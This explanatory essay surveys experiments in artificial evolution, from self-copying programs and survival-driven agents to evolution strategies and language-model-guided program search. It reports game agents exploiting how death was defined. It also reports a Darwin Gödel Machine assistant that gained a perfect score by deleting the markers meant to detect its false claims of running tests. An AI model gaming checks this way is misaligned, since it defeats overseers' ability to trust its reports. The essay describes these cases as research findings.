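Nobody has the resources to rerun natural evolution, but researchers have been running small versions of it in computers for more than sixty years. The experiments differ in how much knowledge the designers put in. In some, programs copy themselves with errors and nobody decides what they should become. In others, a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing proposes each change. The most useful results have mostly come from experiments whose designers supplied a lot of knowledge, which makes it hard to tell how much selection contributed.

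### Programs that copy themselves

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores its candidates and copies the best. Self-copying programs need no score, because the ones that copy themselves fastest or last longest become common. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) traces experiments with such programs back to Darwin, a 1961 game from Bell Labs in which programs tried to stop one another from running. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that could copy itself, and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer that made copying errors. Tens of thousands of different programs descended from it. Some were parasites, which had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. But many lineages became shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy.

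Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself, but in 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google found that one can sometimes arise on its own. They started with a large collection of random programs, repeatedly joined two of them end to end, ran the result and split it again. Programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over, but they did not go on to solve problems.

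In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) evolved self-copying programs in a system called Avida. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could copy itself but do nothing else. A program that performed any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 bits received more computing time, so it copied itself sooner. The simplest operations doubled a program's computing time, while the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match, multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that could do all nine operations received about 33 million times as much computing time as one of the same length that could do none.

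The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU needs at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the strings around. The shortest version the researchers could write had 19 instructions. After nearly 16,000 generations, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU.

The researchers had a record of every ancestor, so they could follow the path to EQU mutation by mutation. In one population it took 111 steps. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU stopped the program from performing the NAND operation and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost the ability. So evolution can sometimes get through a brief drop in fitness,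 if a useful mutation arrives before the damaged lineage dies out.

When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 new populations evolved it, even though these populations tested more programs. Rewarding only EQU is like scoring only a perfect match in the 100-bit example. But when the researchers removed the rewards for just one or two of the simpler operations, 34% of 360 more populations still evolved EQU. An engineer might therefore not need to know in advance which abilities lead to intelligence, as long as the scoring rewards enough of the ones that could.

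*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that Avida's programs also evolved an unintended way to duplicate their whole genomes. But once a program could do all nine operations, it could gain only by copying itself more efficiently, so there was little pressure to evolve new abilities.

### Agents with no goal except survival

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard University's Kempner Institute ran a much larger experiment of this kind without a list of rewarded tasks (*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, 2025). Their worlds are grids of up to a million squares, with land, water and food. More than 60,000 agents can live in one world, each controlled by its own neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. The first networks are random. An agent that collects enough resources can reproduce, and its offspring gets a copy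 of its network with a small random change to every parameter. The networks do not change in any other way.

In one world, the agents had to drink from the sea but could also find food on a beach. Agents without a compass wandered onto the beach, couldn't find their way back and died there. The food stored in their bodies stayed on land, so the population in the water starved. In a typical run, the last agent died after about 185,000 time steps. When the researchers gave the agents a compass, some evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the sea. In one run this began around step 150,000, and by step 200,000 the agents had cleared the beach of food. The population then remained largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps.

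Agents with a compass evolved these trips in every run on grids of at least 256 by 256 squares. In smaller worlds, the results were less reliable and populations were more likely to die out. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that a large population has more time to recover from early accidents. In another world, agents that could see nearby squares spent less time moving and more time eating than blind ones. The sighted agents also attacked each other less often, but about three quarters of their attacks killed.

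The researchers supplied the agents' senses, the list of possible actions and the layout of the networks, but set no goal. They left out memory to keep the computation simple, so an agent responds only to what it senses at that moment and cannot learn during its life. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so these agents could not have evolved it however long the experiment ran.

Schmidgall and Hays let small networks with memory evolve in video games and simulated robots, again selecting only for survival. In one task, an agent died if it let a pole fall off a moving cart. After about 300 births, a network that could balance the pole indefinitely appeared, and its descendants soon filled the population.

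Other agents survived in ways the researchers had not expected. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent died if it missed the ball. The agents evolved to hold the paddle where the computer opponent would return the ball to the same place forever. In Space Invaders, the game and the agent's life ended when the last alien died, so the agents evolved to leave one alien alive and dodge its shots.

These results count against Zare's hope that selection by survival would avoid the flaws of artificial rewards. Someone still had to define death, and the agents exploited that definition as other programs exploit a badly chosen reward. In the tasks where agents became immortal, selection by survival could not improve them any further.

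### Why artificial worlds stop producing anything new

Researchers call a process open-ended if it can keep producing new and more complex things without a fixed limit. Life on Earth is the usual example. Trees created places for climbing animals to live, and those animals became food for new predators and hosts for new parasites.

A random-number generator can produce something different each time, so novelty alone is not evidence of adaptation. In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues compared artificial worlds with versions that had no selection, to try to measure how much of the novelty came from adaptation. They found continuing adaptive innovation in the fossil record, but not in the artificial worlds they tested.

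One reason may be that artificial worlds run out of problems. Avida had nine rewarded operations, and the beach had one rich source of food. In nature, organisms keep creating problems and opportunities for one another. Competing programs can do this too, but they may cycle through the same strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each can replace the next forever without the programs becoming any cleverer.

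The designers also limit what can evolve. Unlike an animal lineage, which can evolve a new sense or a new kind of limb, a Kempner agent cannot grow an eye unless somebody adds one to the program. Larger designs may also have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. Short programs had an advantage in Tierra for the same reason that small brains often have one in nature.

A larger world helps with some of these problems. The Kempner team plans to spread its worlds over several processors, and Walsman hopes that behaviour like that of octopuses or birds will eventually appear. He says "we don't know yet" whether that would take a huge world or a small but well-designed one.

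### Evolving networks and the problems they solve

Engineers who want evolution to produce a particular result usually supply a way to score candidates, and sometimes a good starting design. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves a neural network's structure as well as its connection strengths. It starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs, and mutations gradually add units and connections.

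A new unit often makes a network worse until further mutations have tuned it. NEAT therefore groups similar networks so that they compete mainly with each other, which gives new structures time to improve. It also numbers every new connection so that the program can match up the connections of two parent networks when combining them. In a difficult test, balancing two poles on a cart without information about their speed, NEAT needed about 33,000 trials, roughly a fifth as many as the best earlier method. But the successful networks had only a few units between input and output, and a genome that lists every connection becomes unwieldy for a large network.

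A reasonable-looking score can also lead a search into a dead end. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where some dead ends came close to the exit. When they scored robots by their final distance from the exit, only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When they ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 did. Searching for novelty works well in a maze because the maze has a limited number of places to end up. A search for intelligence could keep finding new behaviours forever without finding a useful one.

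POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves the problems along with the solutions. Each problem is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker. The program makes random changes to existing courses and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. An evolution strategy improves the walker on each course, and the program regularly tests whether a walker from one course would do better on another than that course's current walker.

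These transfers were important. In one case, a walker that shuffled on one knee across flat ground moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When the program moved it back to the flat course, it walked faster than before. POET solved courses that the same evolution strategy could not solve when it trained on them directly. But its courses could vary only in a few ways, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. A later version with more flexible terrain kept producing new challenges for longer, but they were still obstacle courses.

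Clune used POET as an early example of what he calls AI-generating algorithms. In 2019, he proposed that people could reach general intelligence by automating three jobs that researchers now do by hand: designing network architectures, designing learning algorithms and choosing what to train on. Unlike Byrnes, Clune expects automated search to do most of this design work.

In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tested part of this idea with AutoML-Zero, which evolves learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. It began with empty programs and scored them on simple tasks, such as distinguishing two kinds of small picture. It rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and added several refinements that people had also invented. This is better evidence than the 2021 experiment Byrnes criticised, because the designers supplied much less. But the tasks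 were simple and the programs short, so the result is far from evolving a learner that can cope with most problems people face.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies, which change all of a model's parameters at random and move them towards the changes that scored well, have recently worked on much larger networks than before. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used a population of 30, whereas earlier work had used populations of thousands to train networks with at most a few million parameters.

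The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared the evolution strategy with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and gave every method the same total number of puzzle attempts to learn from. These are the percentages of puzzles that five of the models solved, with the better of two settings for GRPO:

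| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The researchers used the same settings for every evolution-strategy run but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model, so the comparison, if anything, favoured reinforcement learning. They think the evolution strategy did better because it adds randomness only once per candidate, when it changes the model's parameters. The candidate then always gives the same answer to the same puzzle. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes a 500-token answer makes 500 partly random choices, and a single score at the end gives little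 information about which ones helped.

In 2026 Hayes and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, using a population of 32, to see how many problems a model could solve if it had several attempts. A model that gets a problem right 10% of the time has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers and keep a correct one.

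On a set of school-level mathematics problems, the evolution strategy typically drew level with reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and did better with more. On three harder sets, a model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned with the evolution strategy solved 84 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. With reinforcement learning, the model gained 52 problems and lost 106, and it had often settled on one wrong answer.

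The comparison on the harder problems used models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, so differences in training may explain part of the result. On the easier problems, the team trained both kinds of model but left out the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. That penalty might have preserved more variety. The results still make evolution strategies a serious alternative for fine-tuning.

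Experiments that apply evolution to pretrained language models are much weaker evidence that trial and error can create intelligence, because gradient descent on human text had already produced the models. In a 2026 paper, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola argue that a pretrained model's parameters are densely surrounded by versions that are good at different tasks, which may be why so few candidates are enough.

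In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) provide a more relevant test, because they trained a small language model from random parameters. They first had to make large populations practical. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million parameters, so each candidate would normally need a million random numbers for that layer. Their method, EGGROLL, generates two lists of 1,000 numbers and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other to produce the million changes. Each candidate's changes are less varied as a result, but adding up the changes from many candidates restores the variety. For models with billions of parameters, EGGROLL made training with large populations about a hundred times faster.

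An evolution strategy with a population of 1,048,576 trained a model to predict text with an average error of 3.40 bits per character. A transformer with the same number of layers and units, trained by a simple form of gradient descent on the same amount of text at each step, reached 3.58. The evolution strategy did better but used about 180 times as much processor time. The comparison also favored the evolution strategy, because developers normally train transformers with better versions of gradient descent.

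Both errors are high. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that predicting each letter of English from only the letter before it leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty. His text had no punctuation or capital letters, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the evolved model had learned little more than which characters tend to follow which. Large models trained by gradient descent get below one bit.

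Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters. Its score rose from 13% to 30% on one set of competition mathematics problems and from 7% to 33% on another, but only from 11% to 13% on a third. Evolution strategies can now improve a capable language model with little computation, but they need far more computation than gradient descent to train even a very limited one, like the small model, from scratch.

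Researchers have proved that the updates of an evolution strategy approach those of gradient descent as a network grows, if the random changes are small enough and certain other conditions hold. An evolution strategy may therefore succeed in very large networks by following nearly the same path as gradient descent.

### When a language model proposes the changes

A language model can also make the changes in an evolutionary process, rather than being evolved itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs this way.

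1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its collection, along with a few other good ones to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. A language model reads the prompt and suggests changes to the program's code.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it automatically.
5. The new program joins the collection if it is good enough or different enough, and the cycle starts again.

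One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two tables of four rows and four columns takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for smaller tables that, when applied twice, reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works even when the tables contain complex numbers. Anyone can check such a method by working through the algebra. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic later published a 48-multiplication version that needs no complex numbers.

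AlphaEvolve started from a human-written program that searched for the multiplications by gradient descent, and evolved a better version of that program rather than searching for the multiplications directly. It did worse when the developers made the language model keep changing the original program instead of building on its best results, so selection still mattered.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to a programming assistant. The assistant consists of a language model and the ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. In each cycle, the system picks an assistant from its collection and shows it records of tasks it failed. The assistant proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps any version that can still edit code, even one that scores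 worse than its parent, because its descendants may score better.

After 80 cycles, the best assistant's score on a test of fixing real software faults had risen from 20% to 50%. It had gained better tools for editing files, and it tried several solutions before choosing one. The language model itself never changed, so the experiment improved only how the assistant used its abilities. When the researchers asked for an assistant that would stop falsely claiming to have run tests, one version cheated, getting a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect false claims.

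Similar systems followed in 2026. Zhang and colleagues' *Hyperagents* lets the system edit the procedure that proposes improvements, which its predecessor kept fixed. In *Nature*, Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google described a system in which a language model rewrites scientific software and a tree search selects which versions to develop further. It produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

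In all these systems, a language model proposes changes to programs, and selection decides which programs survive. A random change to a program usually breaks it, whereas the model's suggestions draw on a great deal of working code and on what people have tried before. If one random change in a million were useful, and one in a hundred of the model's suggestions were, a suggestion would be 10,000 times as likely to be useful as a random change, an advantage worth about 13 bits of information. In Turing's analogy, the language model is the experimenter who can trace a weakness and think of a cure.

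These systems are good evidence that selection helps even when the proposer already has a lot of knowledge built in, but they don't show whether selection could have produced such a proposer without people.

### No general intelligence from an uninformed start

No evolutionary system that started without human knowledge has reached general intelligence. The closest results are agents that can find food, play simple games or balance poles; small programs that learn to classify pictures; and a language model that can barely spell. Nothing suggests that any of these was close to a wider breakthrough when its experiment ended.

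The experiments may have been too small. In the largest Kempner world, running the networks of 60,000 agents for two million steps, at about 50,000 operations per agent per step, would take roughly 6 × 10^15 operations. That is about 25 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for rerunning evolution. We should expect failure at this scale even if a full rerun would reliably succeed.

But more computation would not have helped Avida's programs once they had mastered all nine operations, or Pong players that could already live forever, because their worlds gave no further reward for being cleverer. Some of the agents also had no way to learn during their lives. Letting them learn would make each test longer, which was one of Byrnes's objections to searching for learners.

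The way programs represent brains may be another obstacle. Most of these systems copy and mutate every connection separately, while an animal's genome contains rules for growing a brain. One change to a rule can enlarge a whole region or repeat a useful circuit. Finally, general intelligence may be so improbable that even a large, rich and well-designed world would almost never produce it.

Present experiments cannot separate these explanations because they are at once small, simple and limited in what they can evolve. Researchers could learn more by adding memory to agents like those at the Kempner Institute, then enlarging the world in one experiment and making its problems more varied in another. If new abilities kept appearing as the world grew, lack of scale would become the more likely explanation for the failures so far. If new abilities stopped appearing even in much larger worlds,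 more computation alone would look less promising.
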